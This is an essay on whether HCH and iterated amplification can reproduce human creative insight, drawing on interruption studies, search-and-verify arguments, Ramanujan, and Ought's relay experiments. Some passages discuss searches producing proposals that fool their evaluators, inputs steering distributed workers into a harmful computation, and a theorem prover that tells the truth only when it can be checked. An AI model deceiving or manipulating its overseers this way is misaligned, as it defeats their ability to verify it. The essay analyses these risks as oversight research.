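An interruption costs people only seconds on a simple peg puzzle, but programmers can lose much more time. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed records of 10,000 programming sessions by 86 people. After a break, a programmer typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again. Programmers who had stopped in the middle of an edit resumed within a minute only about 10% of the time. They often looked through other parts of the program first, apparently to remind themselves how it worked. These were ordinary working days, so some of the delay may have had other causes, such as reading email.

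A delay of that length would leave a copy with a fifteen-minute episode almost no time for new work, but it would take up only about 2% to 3% of an eight-hour working day. So if the claim about uninterrupted time is right for work like programming, it is a strong argument against very short episodes but a weak one against day-long ones.

Interruptions don't always make work worse. Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer a set of emails, and interrupted some of them with questions. The interrupted people finished about two minutes sooner, with no measurable loss of quality, though they felt more stress and effort. Each email was a small task, so people had little to remember from one to the next. But when Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues (2014) interrupted students who were planning or writing an essay, graders gave the interrupted essays lower marks, presumably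 because the writer of an essay must keep track of an argument from one paragraph to the next.

An unfinished task can also hurt performance on the next one. Sophie Leroy (2009) found that people who switched tasks often kept thinking about the previous one, especially if they hadn't finished it, and did worse on the new task as a result. She called this attention residue. HCH has an advantage here over one mind doing many things, because a fresh copy starts its question without thinking about any other.

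### Why experts can resume quickly

Altmann and Trafton's model makes it seem surprising that anyone can put down a novel and understand the next page a week later. K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch offered an explanation in 1995. Ordinary working memory holds only a few things for a short time, but they argued that people with enough skill in a domain can quickly store what they are working on in long-term memory, organized so that a few cues will bring it back. They called this long-term working memory.

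Part of their evidence came from experiments by Murray Glanzer and colleagues, who interrupted people between sentences of a text with an unrelated task, which should have emptied their ordinary working memory. The interrupted readers understood the text as well as people who read it without stopping, and needed only about a third of a second longer for the first sentence after the interruption. Chess players can also do something else for half a minute and still remember a position well, because they have stored it as a few familiar patterns instead of thirty separate pieces.

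The skill is specific to its domain. Someone who can resume a chess game at once may still lose track of an interrupted calculation. The skill also depends on the material fitting patterns the person already knows. A reader knows how stories work, but a mathematician with a half-formed concept may have no established way to remember it. Interruptions could do the most harm then, but these experiments didn't test that, because none of them used a concept that was new to everyone.

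Even so, the theory explains how Poincaré could work for only an hour or two a day. He had to get back into the problem each morning, but his expertise probably made this fast.

### What a new copy starts without

Long immersion in a problem gives a person stored knowledge and a temporary state of mind. The stored knowledge includes what they know about the field and what they have learned about the problem, such as which approaches failed and what the failures had in common. It lasts through nights and holidays. The temporary state includes the current subgoal and the reason for writing the last line on the page. It fades within seconds or minutes unless something restores it.

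An interruption takes away only the temporary state. Experts can often rebuild it in seconds, while programmers seem to need about 15 minutes. The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that a breakthrough needs weeks of uninterrupted work. A few uninterrupted hours may well matter, as Poincaré's night suggests, but a day-long episode provides them.

More is lost when an episode ends. The next copy still has everything H knew before the work began, including the years of training that Hayes found to be common. But it lacks the temporary state and whatever earlier copies learned about the problem and didn't write down. On the omnibus, Poincaré was no longer holding his mathematics in mind, but he still remembered what he had learned about these functions, whereas a new copy in HCH would lack both the temporary state and the memories.

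The studies of interruption probably underestimate how long a new copy would need to get started. Parnin and Rugaber's programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to get back into code they had often written themselves. Someone seeing the same code for the first time would need longer, even with the same training, and might need days if the program was large.

Poincaré's 15 to 30 hours of work before his first result would fit into an episode of a few days, the length Christiano once had in mind for considered judgment. A copy with only one day would have to skip much of that work. It could easily skip the failed attempts if somebody told it which ones they were. But Poincaré may also have been learning how these functions behave during those attempts, and a copy could save that time only if it could learn the same things from his notes faster than he had.

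## Replacing insight with many short attempts and a check

A copy of Poincaré with only one day might not find what he found in two weeks, but HCH can put the same question to a huge number of copies. Each could make one guess, and other copies could check the guesses. If one guess in a million is right and the checkers recognize it, HCH gets the answer even though no copy has worked for more than a day.

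### Insight as search

In his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. The approach, iterated amplification, trains an AI system to imitate a person who has the system's help, then repeats this with the improved system, which should bring the result closer and closer to HCH. A commenter asked whether the approach could reproduce creative insight, and guessed that in the hours or years before an insight, the brain builds conceptual frameworks and uses them to guide a search. People can't observe how their own brains do this, so they have no obvious way to break the work into sub-questions.

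Christiano gave his most direct answer that year in the discussion of a critique published by MIRI, an alignment research institute in Berkeley. He wrote that a brute-force search over solutions can simulate a stroke of insight, perhaps by sampling candidates from what a person would propose. Nobody needs to know how insight works, as long as one copy comes up with the idea and others recognize that it is good.

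In the critique, Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano's answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse. Christiano himself acknowledged that, with this answer, a powerful search may find a proposal that fools whoever evaluates it. The hard part then becomes building an evaluator that is safe against such proposals.

Some psychologists think that individual creators already work by search and selection. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defends a theory in which people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep those that do. In his formal version, an idea's creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), where *p* is the chance that the person comes up with the idea at the outset, *u* is how useful it is, and *v* is how much the person already knows about its usefulness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A useful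 idea that the person is certain to think of at the outset scores 0. A maximally useful idea scores 0.99 if the person had a 1% chance of thinking of it at the outset and knew nothing about its usefulness.

If that is right, highly creative ideas are rare by definition, and someone has to test them to learn their value. A large group of copies is well suited to both finding and testing such ideas. Critics of the theory object that experts' ideas are far from blind, because their knowledge guides them towards promising ones. This objection matters for HCH if experts gain that knowledge by working on the problem itself.

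### Covering the possibilities

Another participant objected that the copies would need to order the candidates so that they looked at different ones and missed none. This is easy if the candidates can be listed, but harder if a solution contains real numbers, which cannot all be listed. Christiano replied that the copies can pick at random. If there are *N* equally likely candidates, *N* random picks have about a 63% chance of including any particular one, and 3*N* picks have about a 95% chance. Random picking therefore takes only a few times as many picks as working through a perfect list. With real numbers, a pick just has to land close enough to a solution, as long as the checkers can tell that it is close.

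The size of the space is a more serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10⁷⁴ possible strings of twenty words. Even the 2¹⁰⁰ copies in Shah's example, about 10³⁰, could read only a negligible fraction of them. The ideal HCH has no limit on copies and could in principle read them all, but any finite version has to rely on what a person would propose, so it inherits that person's blind spots along with their good sense.

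Independent guesses also waste information. The same participant pointed out that what someone learns in one branch of a search can be useful in another, but short-lived workers see only their own branch. Christiano answered that a copy could have others redo another whole branch whenever it mattered. This is extremely wasteful, but he didn't intend HCH to be efficient. The trained AI system was supposed to provide the speed. The game-playing program AlphaZero works in a similar way. It explores a small part of the possible moves, trains a neural network to imitate the result, and uses the network to search further next time.

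The commenter who had asked about insight doubted that this would carry hunches over to harder problems. Suppose a system has learned to find short strings of zeros and ones that pass some test, using a trick for guessing the first digit from the question. To find a longer string, it asks one helper to search the strings that start with 0 and another to search those that start with 1. Each helper knows the trick but can't use it, because the system has already fixed the first digit. William Saunders, another researcher interested in the scheme, is among those who worked on such problems. One suggestion in the thread was to ask first how likely each half is to contain a solution. That would recover this trick, but some tricks don't work by favoring one half over the other.

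### One long run or many short ones

Suppose HCH has six hours of thinking time for a problem, which it could give to one copy or split among 36 fresh copies, ten minutes each. The better choice depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of solving the problem in the next moment, given that it is still unsolved. Learning should raise this rate over time, but fixation should lower it, because a wrong idea gets stronger while someone keeps looking.

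A convenient formula for the probability that a problem is still unsolved after time *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Whatever the value of *k*, 63% of attempts succeed by time λ. The hazard rate falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1.

A single run of length *n*τ fails with probability exp(−*n*^*k* (τ/λ)^*k*). If *n* separate attempts of length τ are independent, they all fail with probability S(τ)^*n* = exp(−*n* (τ/λ)^*k*). The two expressions differ only in having *n*^*k* or *n*, so restarting is better when *k* is below 1 and worse when *k* is above 1.

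The table is an illustration with made-up values of *k*, and with λ set to six hours.

| *k* | One run of six hours succeeds | At least one of 36 ten-minute attempts succeeds | Ten-minute attempts needed to match the six-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 36 |
| 2 | 63% | 2.7% | 1,296 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.00006% | about 60 million |

At *k* = 2, HCH has enough copies to match the six-hour run by restarting. It would need 1,296 of them, using 216 hours of thinking in total, so restarting looks hopeless if only six hours are available. Even the 60 million attempts needed at *k* = 5 are far fewer than the 1.1 billion episodes in the ten-level tree described earlier. A rising hazard rate means that short episodes need much more total thinking time, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

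The formula gives every attempt some chance of success from the first second, but a real problem may require a minimum amount of time. If nobody can see the connection between Fuchsian functions and non-Euclidean geometry before spending ten hours with the functions, a billion one-hour attempts from scratch will all fail. Each short attempt also has to include time for reading the problem. If that takes five of the ten minutes, the chance that at least one of the 36 attempts succeeds is still 98.6% at *k* = 0.5, but only 0.7% at *k* = 2.

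Most of the experiments described so far can't be used to estimate *k* for real problems, because they report only how many people succeeded within a limit. For the puzzles in PsyPost's article, 36% of attempts succeeded with 30 seconds and 66% with 90, which gives a crude estimate of about 0.8. At least one of three independent 30-second attempts would succeed 74% of the time, a little better than one 90-second attempt. Sio and colleagues' students also did worse as they went on. They solved about a third of the misleading problems in their first 30 seconds, but only 19% of those left in the next 30.

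Even good curves from groups of people could mislead the designers of HCH. Suppose half of a group can never solve a puzzle, while each person in the other half has the same chance of solving it in every minute, which amounts to 63% over ten minutes. The whole group's success rate is 32% in the first ten minutes, but only 17% in the next ten among those still working. The hazard rate falls because capable people solve the puzzle and leave, though nobody has become fixated, and restarting someone who can't solve it would achieve nothing.

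There seems to be no usable curve for problems that take months of preparation. Hayes's study of composers suggests a curve that rises steeply over a career, but for HCH we need to know how it continues for an H who is already experienced.

### Three hundred copies of one person

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the right idea and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the attempts are made by copies of one person, so they may all fail for the same reason. If that person can never reach the idea within an episode, the chance of success is zero however many attempts are made.

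We often won't know which situation we are in. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that H can reach the idea at all, and if so, a 2% chance on each attempt. One attempt then has a 1% chance of success, but 300 attempts have just under a 50% chance, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. We can't distinguish this case from the one where 300 attempts have a 95% chance by running a single copy, because one attempt has the same 1% chance in both.

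The hopscotch riddle shows how much differences between people can matter. If H thinks of playgrounds easily, most copies might solve it, but if H never played hopscotch, perhaps none would. Asking H again is quite different from asking another person, because every copy shares H's background.

Identical copies given the same question will give the same answer every time, so HCH needs some source of variation before repeated attempts make sense. It could sample from the different things H might say on different occasions. This helps when H thinks of the right idea now and then, but does little when H lacks a necessary concept. In a discussion of how amplification would handle translation, someone argued that repeating the work with different random choices won't supply a concept that the task requires and the worker lacks. Another participant agreed, and thought that recovering in the middle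 of the task might require reinventing linguistics from scratch. They were more hopeful if the system later learned that its translation was wrong, though it might be hard to find which of many workers had caused the error.

Rewording a problem is more promising than repeating it. Mosconi made the puzzle about the three boxes much easier by rewording it, and HCH could have some copies reword a problem in many ways before others try to solve it. The copies that reword it share H's assumptions too, but they can help without knowing which assumption is wrong, as long as they produce enough different versions that at least one doesn't suggest it.

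One could also build the system from several people with different backgrounds, which would help with the hopscotch riddle and probably with physics. For values, though, this system would answer a somewhat different question, because HCH was supposed to specify one person's enlightened judgment. If the decisive moral idea can only come from somebody else, H has to be able to recognize it as an improvement by H's own standards.

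### Whether sudden answers are right

HCH would need less checking if copies could tell which of their ideas were right. Sudden ideas tend to feel right, so each copy could report only those that came with an "aha". Carola Salvi, quoted in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, warned that people may trust such ideas only because they tend to report the insights that worked.

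Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, tested this in four experiments using remote associates problems, anagrams, fragments of line drawings, and rebuses (puzzles that represent a phrase by arranging words or pictures). After each answer, people said whether they had reached it through insight or analysis. Insight answers were right more often in all four experiments. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports that 93.7% of insight answers and 78.3% of analytic answers were correct, with 15 seconds for each problem.

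Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight enters awareness all at once, after unconscious work has finished. Someone reasoning step by step always has a partial answer to offer and may guess too early. Consistent with this, people who used analysis had a higher ratio of wrong answers to timeouts. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* adds that such guesses are especially likely under time pressure. Part of insight's advantage may therefore come from the 15-second limit, and HCH could get some of the same benefit by telling copies to leave the answer blank if they haven't finished.

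*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* also found, in a sample of more than 400 people, that insight answers were right more often than analytic ones, but the success rates were much lower. On remote associates problems, 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of analytic ones. On TriBond, a game about what three things have in common, 38% of insight answers and 19% of analytic ones were right, so most insights were wrong. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* found a correlation of 0.40 between "aha" feelings and accuracy, both on remote associates problems and on classic insight problems. A correlation of that size makes an "aha" a useful hint that an answer is right, but far from a substitute for checking it.

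People seem to use the feeling of insight to check their answers. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that the feeling is a quick substitute for going through the evidence. This usually works on puzzles, since answers that come with the feeling tend to be correct. But in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, a study of Russian rebuses, stronger "aha" feelings went with more confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. One explanation is that people take a sudden increase in ease as a sign of truth, whatever caused it.

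Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed in 2020 that an unrelated "aha" can make a claim more convincing. They gave 300 people statements with one word scrambled. People rated a statement as truer if they had unscrambled the word, especially if they had an "aha" while doing so, even though solving an anagram is no evidence about the statement that contains it. This held for false statements too.

In a 2022 study, Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues deliberately produced false insights. People first studied words on one theme, then saw anagrams that resembled another word on that theme but had a different solution. Many gave the word that fitted the theme, and some had an "aha" about it. If a question to HCH contains such a misleading theme, it will affect every copy that reads it. Three hundred copies might all report the same sudden and convincing idea, and their agreement would look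 like strong evidence but be little better than a single report.

Researchers can measure accuracy on these puzzles because they all have right answers. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* notes that people also have "aha" moments when coming up with ideas for open-ended tasks. Researchers have no answer key for those tasks, and HCH wouldn't have one either.

### Checking a proof, checking a concept

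For some problems, checking an answer is easy even if finding it is very hard. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its own formal language. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the idea came from insight, luck or a search through many bad ideas. For example, Reservoir, a catalogue of projects for the proof assistant Lean, includes a project that turned an informal proof about an open problem in combinatorics into a form that Lean can check. The language model GPT-5.4 Pro produced the informal proof.

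Most questions have no such checker, and a weak one gets worse as the search gets larger. Suppose that one proposal in a million is right, and that the checkers accept every right proposal and one wrong proposal in 10,000. Out of 100 million proposals, they will accept about 100 right ones and about 10,000 wrong ones, so about 99% of what they accept is wrong. A second round of checking helps if the new checkers make different mistakes, but a wrong proposal that fools one copy of H will probably fool the next.

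In the thread about creative insight, someone observed that a single person's search is fairly safe partly because it is small. The person's habits steer the search towards sensible ideas, and it either finds something or stops. HCH would lose that protection if it searched on a scale no human could. The suggested remedy was to use whatever search habits people can explain and to limit the size of the search, even if the solutions are worse.

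Christiano mainly hopes that evaluation can be much larger than search. Thousands of copies could examine a single proposal, each looking at one assumption or consequence. It would also help to show each copy too little text to manipulate it. Eric Langlois won $3,000 in the contest partly for arguing that this may not protect the system as a whole. Such workers can together carry out any computation, so some input might make them carry out a harmful one even though each worker sees only harmless pieces. Saunders added that workers who see less may find it harder to notice the attack. Langlois also argued that people will be tempted to use HCH to search over actions and rate their outcomes, which fails if the person misjudges some outcomes.

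New philosophical ideas vary in how hard they are to check. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. He described people who have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck. A philosopher can see within a few minutes that such a case is a problem for the definition. HCH could plausibly find and recognize an argument like this through many short attempts. Philosophers have since proposed many better definitions of knowledge, but after sixty years they still can't settle which is right, so more proposals wouldn't be much use to them.

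Some insights also change the standards for judging them. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, which people once took as evidence that the earth stands still, since otherwise the tower would move away while the stone fell. On Paul Feyerabend's reading, Galileo had to redefine "rest" and "motion" to reconcile this observation with a moving earth. A checker who kept the old meanings would have rejected the right theory because the falling stone seemed to refute it.

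HCH could ask some copies to adopt a new concept provisionally and work out what it would explain. This is slower than checking a proof, but learning to use a stated concept may still take much less time than inventing it. Christiano's reply therefore works well for proofs and counterexamples. For a new moral concept, it changes the question from whether a copy can think of the concept to whether a copy can appreciate it within an episode, which no experiment described here has measured.

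### Matching Ramanujan

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the best-known example of someone whose ideas seemed to come from nowhere. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly without proofs, and credited his ability to his family's goddess. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of the results. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could match an AI theorem prover that reasoned in Ramanujan's style. Zhu thought that breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps was enough to verify such results, but saw no reason it should reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

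One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew as soon as he heard the puzzle that the answer was a continued fraction, and only had to ask himself which one.

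The two sums are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If we write *p* for 2*n* + 1 and *q* for 2*x*, this becomes *p*² − 2*q*² = 1. It is a case of Pell's equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting this off after one term, then two, then three, and so on gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408, ... Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a solution *p*/*q*. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, the only answer in the required range.

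Seen this way, Ramanujan's reply is less mysterious. A commenter on Zhu's post argued that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute, and that the step from there to continued fractions is standard. Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for years. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who studied the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan once told a visitor that 1729, the number of the visitor's taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Berndt, Ramanujan had written this down years earlier.

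If the commenter is right, an HCH made of copies of Ramanujan would have no trouble with the street problem, because every copy would start with his knowledge. An H without that knowledge could search for formulas instead. *Ramanujan Machine* (Selsam and Commelin, 2021) discusses a project that uses computers to look for conjectures about mathematical constants. A computer can test such a formula by calculating both sides to many digits, which makes bad guesses easy to discard, but a match doesn't prove the formula or show whether it is important. Commelin found the project interesting but complained that its creators had overhyped the results.

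Zhu's question also concerned Christiano's hope that HCH could "epistemically dominate" other computations, meaning roughly that it would know everything they know and could use that knowledge at least as well. Otherwise an AI system might act on knowledge that its overseers lack. Christiano later wrote that HCH may use an intuition simply because it works. If HCH has proved a theorem prover's first thousand claims by other means, it can reasonably trust the next one.

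Claims that HCH can't check are harder to trust. A prover that always tells the truth and one that does so only when someone can check would both have made the same thousand correct claims, so the record can't change the odds between them. HCH has to rely on how likely it thought each was to begin with. Someone objected that the second, dangerous kind of prover might keep a probability of almost 50%. To rule it out, HCH would have to know what is going on inside the prover.

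Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often questioned Christiano's proposals, thought HCH would have to work out how and why the prover succeeds, then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. He found this plausible but doubted that HCH could do it efficiently. Christiano had assumed that understanding a computation would take at most some fixed multiple of the steps needed to run it. If the multiple is ten, understanding a prover that runs for a million steps takes ten million steps. If the steps needed grow with the square of the prover's steps, it takes a trillion, and Dai thought the growth could be faster still.

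It could take that much work because HCH might first need a new theory. To understand why the prover tries one proof before another, for example, it might need a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Finding one would itself be a conceptual breakthrough, so HCH would need to be able to make such breakthroughs before it could take over the prover's ability to make them. A reply to Dai suggested a weaker rule, under which HCH treats any computation as problematic if it can't understand it with the computation available to it. This would make HCH safer from a prover like Ramanujan, but HCH couldn't use the prover's theorems.

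## Passing an unfinished idea to another thinker

Someone who has worked on a hard problem for a day without solving it may still have formed a rough picture of it, come to distrust a few approaches, and begun to suspect that one odd case matters. If a copy in HCH has got this far when its episode ends, its successor gets only what it managed to write down.

### Alchemists who live for half an hour

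In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) described a case he thought HCH couldn't handle. Each copy works for one day in total, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. Yudkowsky asked how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how a surface curves, and the method uses these derivatives without writing out the whole table. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but they need to know calculus to design anything with the method.

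The copies could still carry out the steps of a program that invents the method for them, as clerks can follow rules they don't understand. But then the program would be doing the thinking. Because the copies couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or ill, there would be little point in building HCH out of a person whose judgment we trust.

Choosing an H who already knows calculus would avoid the problem in this example, but the same difficulty would remain in a field that nobody has developed yet.

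Someone else in the discussion described the difficulty in terms of state, meaning everything a thinker must keep track of to take the next step. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, keeps its whole state in one table of numbers. Anyone who knows the rules can take the table, do one step and pass it on. The commenter thought creative scientific work had a much "wider" state, which includes the scientist's current position, everything they have tried and their earlier judgments about where to go next. If nobody can compress that state, a scientist might spend a week absorbing all the earlier work, run out of time and give way to another who does the same.

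Alex Zhu compared HCH to the alchemists in a short story by Scott Alexander. Each alchemist spends years learning what his predecessors knew, and has only the rest of his life to add to it. The alchemists employ redactors, who rewrite this knowledge so that the next generation can learn it faster. Zhu expected HCH to face similar limits, which would be much tighter if "thought-lifespans" shrank from about 30 years to about 30 minutes.

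If an episode lasts *t* and catching up takes *d*, the share left for new work is (*t* − *d*)/*t*. An alchemist who studies for 20 of his 30 years has a third left. A copy who reads for two days of a seven-day episode has 71% left. In a thirty-minute episode, a copy can't finish those two days of reading, and adding more copies doesn't help.

The share also shrinks as the work goes on, because there is more to read. Suppose that every hour of new thinking adds *c* hours to the reading time of each later copy. Once earlier copies have done *W* hours of new thinking, the next copy reads for *cW* hours and adds *t* − *cW*. After *n* copies, the total is

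*W* = (*t*/*c*)(1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*)

With eight-hour episodes and six minutes of reading for every hour of earlier thinking (*c* = 0.1), ten copies working in turn do about 52 hours of new thinking in total, and 22 copies do about 72. The chain can never get past 80 hours, because at that point the reading takes up the whole episode. Condensing the notes so that they take half as long to read doubles this limit. A good theory can also replace most of the notes that led to it. A student who learns natural selection doesn't have to read Darwin's notebooks about monads. The limit therefore matters most before the breakthrough, when nobody knows which notes can be dropped.

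Christiano asked Zhu whether he really believed that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. Zhu said he would be surprised if they couldn't, because each might need only a day or two to catch up. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 190 years of thinking between them. He thought they could do it only by becoming "human transistors", each performing a tiny step of a computation that none of them understands.

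### Splitting an idea among many people

Christiano's main reply was that no single copy has to take in everything. The copies could pass around a theory of the form "reality is the one thing that satisfies both A and B", with one copy responsible for A and another for B.

Suppose that doctors are looking for the cause of a new disease, which must spread through water and spare children. One copy can know all the evidence about water and another all the evidence about children, and each can judge every suggested cause without knowing what the other knows. This is a good way to test suggestions, but it is less clear who would notice that the two facts together point to a cause nobody has suggested, since that seems to require one mind that knows both. HCH could give each pair of facts to a different copy. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but they make about 166 million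 groups of three, and an idea may depend on more facts than that. Christiano accepted that it was an open question whether spreading knowledge out this way would work.

Christiano was more confident about knowledge that people can formalize. Yudkowsky had earlier offered calculus as an example of understanding that couldn't be distributed. Christiano answered that copies can pass formal statements to one another and apply the rules to them. A person with good intuition quickly reaches conclusions that would take a long time to derive from the rules, but HCH can take that long.

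This answer is incomplete, as the history of calculus shows. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians didn't define its basic concepts rigorously until the nineteenth. In between, they reasoned about infinitely small quantities that nobody could satisfactorily define. A copy with an unfinished idea will probably have to pass it on before anyone knows how to formalize it, too. Generations of students learned calculus during that time from textbooks and worked examples, so a new thinker can learn an idea without a rigorous definition, although those students needed much longer than a day.

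Wei Dai pointed out that some abilities may exist only in a trained brain. Someone who learned a task through long practice may be able to do it only with the kind of input they practised on. A translator who learned by reading whole passages might be little better than a dictionary if a passage were split among copies of them who each saw only one word. Similarly, a scientist may need to hold an entire hypothesis in mind to use their trained judgment.

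Christiano called this a "tight impossibility argument" and agreed that HCH would have to learn such a skill again from scratch. He didn't think this was fatal, because HCH can lose some of H's skills as long as it can work out what to do from the data, even for tasks H has never practised. The argument is strongest for schemes in which each copy sees very little, perhaps less than 100 bits (about a dozen letters), since a copy that can read ten pages can hold a ten-page hypothesis.

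Christiano hoped to settle some of this by experiment. In 2018 he thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and that good demonstrations would exist within a year or two. When someone asked about the demonstrations two years later, he said they hadn't happened. His team was making reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

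### An hour compared with a century

In a series of posts about factored cognition, Rafael Harth compared a copy at the top of an HCH tree, with one hour to think, to a single person who thinks for a hundred years. He argued that both split problems into parts. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head will probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 first, and someone choosing a present will ask what the recipient's hobbies are. So if the person with a hundred years can solve problems that the tree can't, splitting itself isn't the reason.

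Harth blamed two other things. First, the century thinker can go back and forth between asking and answering millions of times, with each new question able to depend on all the earlier answers, while a copy has only an hour to do this. Second, to pass on an insight, one copy has to put it into words and another has to understand those words.

He used a simple model to show why going back and forth matters so much. People who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so he assumed that each answer increases understanding by a fixed fraction *c* of its current level. After *n* questions, understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*n*.

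Suppose that *c* is 0.1 and the copy asks one question a minute. After an hour, its understanding has grown by a factor of about 300. The century thinker must answer each question personally in a few seconds, so Harth supposed that each one helps only a thousandth as much. The century thinker catches up after about 57,000 questions. At ten seconds each, these take about 160 hours, a tiny fraction of the century.

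Harth's calculation concerns a single copy, but we can add a successor who reads its notes. If the notes preserved only 1% of what the first copy understood, another sixty questions would still bring the successor to about three times the first copy's level, and a chain of copies could keep improving. But if reading the notes takes 50 of the 60 minutes, the successor has time for only ten questions, which increase understanding by a factor of 2.6. The notes must then preserve at least 39% of the first copy's understanding to prevent a decline. Nobody knows how to measure such a percentage for a real idea, and steady exponential growth is only a guess. Harth himself says that real progress is highly discontinuous. Still, the model suggests that short episodes hinder progress most when catching up is slow and the notes also lose a lot of understanding.

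A copy could try to save time by asking other copies which questions to ask. Harth doubts that this would help enough, because the best next question usually depends on the answers to earlier ones, and finding the perfect questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. When he started his own series, for example, he wrote posts about two sub-questions that turned out to be bad, and he says he wouldn't have realized this without writing the posts.

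One of the series' main concepts started as a footnote. If Harth had been a copy answering another copy's narrow question, he might have left the footnote out, and the other copy would never have known about it. Some versions of HCH reduce this risk by letting a copy ask the same helper further questions, or refer one helper to another who knows more. Harth thinks these versions fix the problem of missing context but leave most of the other problems unsolved.

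Steven Byrnes made a related objection in a comment. He thinks a person's understanding consists of a huge number of small routines that are mostly inactive. Each becomes active when a relevant situation comes up, like an employee who sits quietly through a meeting until a colleague suggests something the employee tried last week. In factored cognition, he wrote, you present your report and then leave the room, so you can't speak up if something you know becomes relevant an hour later.

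This is the problem of the missed cue again, and HCH could deal with it in a similarly labor-intensive way. It could keep a thousand old reports, assign each to a copy, and ask every copy after each new development whether its report bears on it. A thousand developments would then take a million checks. The method works only if a reader can recognize the connection from the report alone, without having done the work behind it.

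Harth was 85% confident that Ought would not get a group of people to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if none of them knew the material and each had at most thirty minutes. Before writing the series, he would have said between 50% and 60%. At least one person more hopeful about factored cognition also didn't expect such a success, at least with a small group and no additional tricks. A real HCH would have far more copies than any experiment has participants, so it could succeed even if such a group failed.

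### Ten minutes for each programmer

Ought had already tried something easier between September and November 2018, when its researchers had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple puzzle is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes. The first saw only the problem, and every later player also saw a shared document of notes and the code so far. The relay ended when somebody got the right answer, which the website could check.

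The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Ought's researchers estimated that one of these players, working alone, would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. A success rate of one in ten looks poor given the average of 72 minutes of work per problem, though players spread their work unevenly. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes each.

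The longest chain worked on the problem "Pandigital Step Numbers". A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9, so the program had to keep track of which digits it had already used. One line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. Forty-one people worked on the problem in turn, for nearly seven hours in total, and the mistake was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a large piece of code within ten minutes.

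One person with seven hours could have thrown the program away and started again, which no player had time to do. A tree of workers might have done better than the chain. Three workers could each have written the faulty part from the same short description, and a fourth could have compared the results. But somebody would have had to describe that part precisely enough for a person who didn't know the rest of the program to write it.

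Other attempts went better. On a problem called "Prize Strings", players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. Thirteen attempts at "A Scoop of Blancmange" ended with an answer wrong by only 0.00000001.

One participant later said that on taking over, they sometimes found a ten-page document with no clear next step, and reading it took the full ten minutes. The most productive turns came when a predecessor had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem. For example, the program for one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the participant could write in ten minutes.

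The players gradually developed ways to save their successors time. They tagged their notes to mark what mattered, crossed out ideas that had failed, and sometimes spent a whole turn tidying the document. A reader of the results suggested formalizing this by telling one player in every few to do nothing but organize the notes. This would be worth testing, because a player who expects to write code has little reason to give up ten minutes to help someone else.

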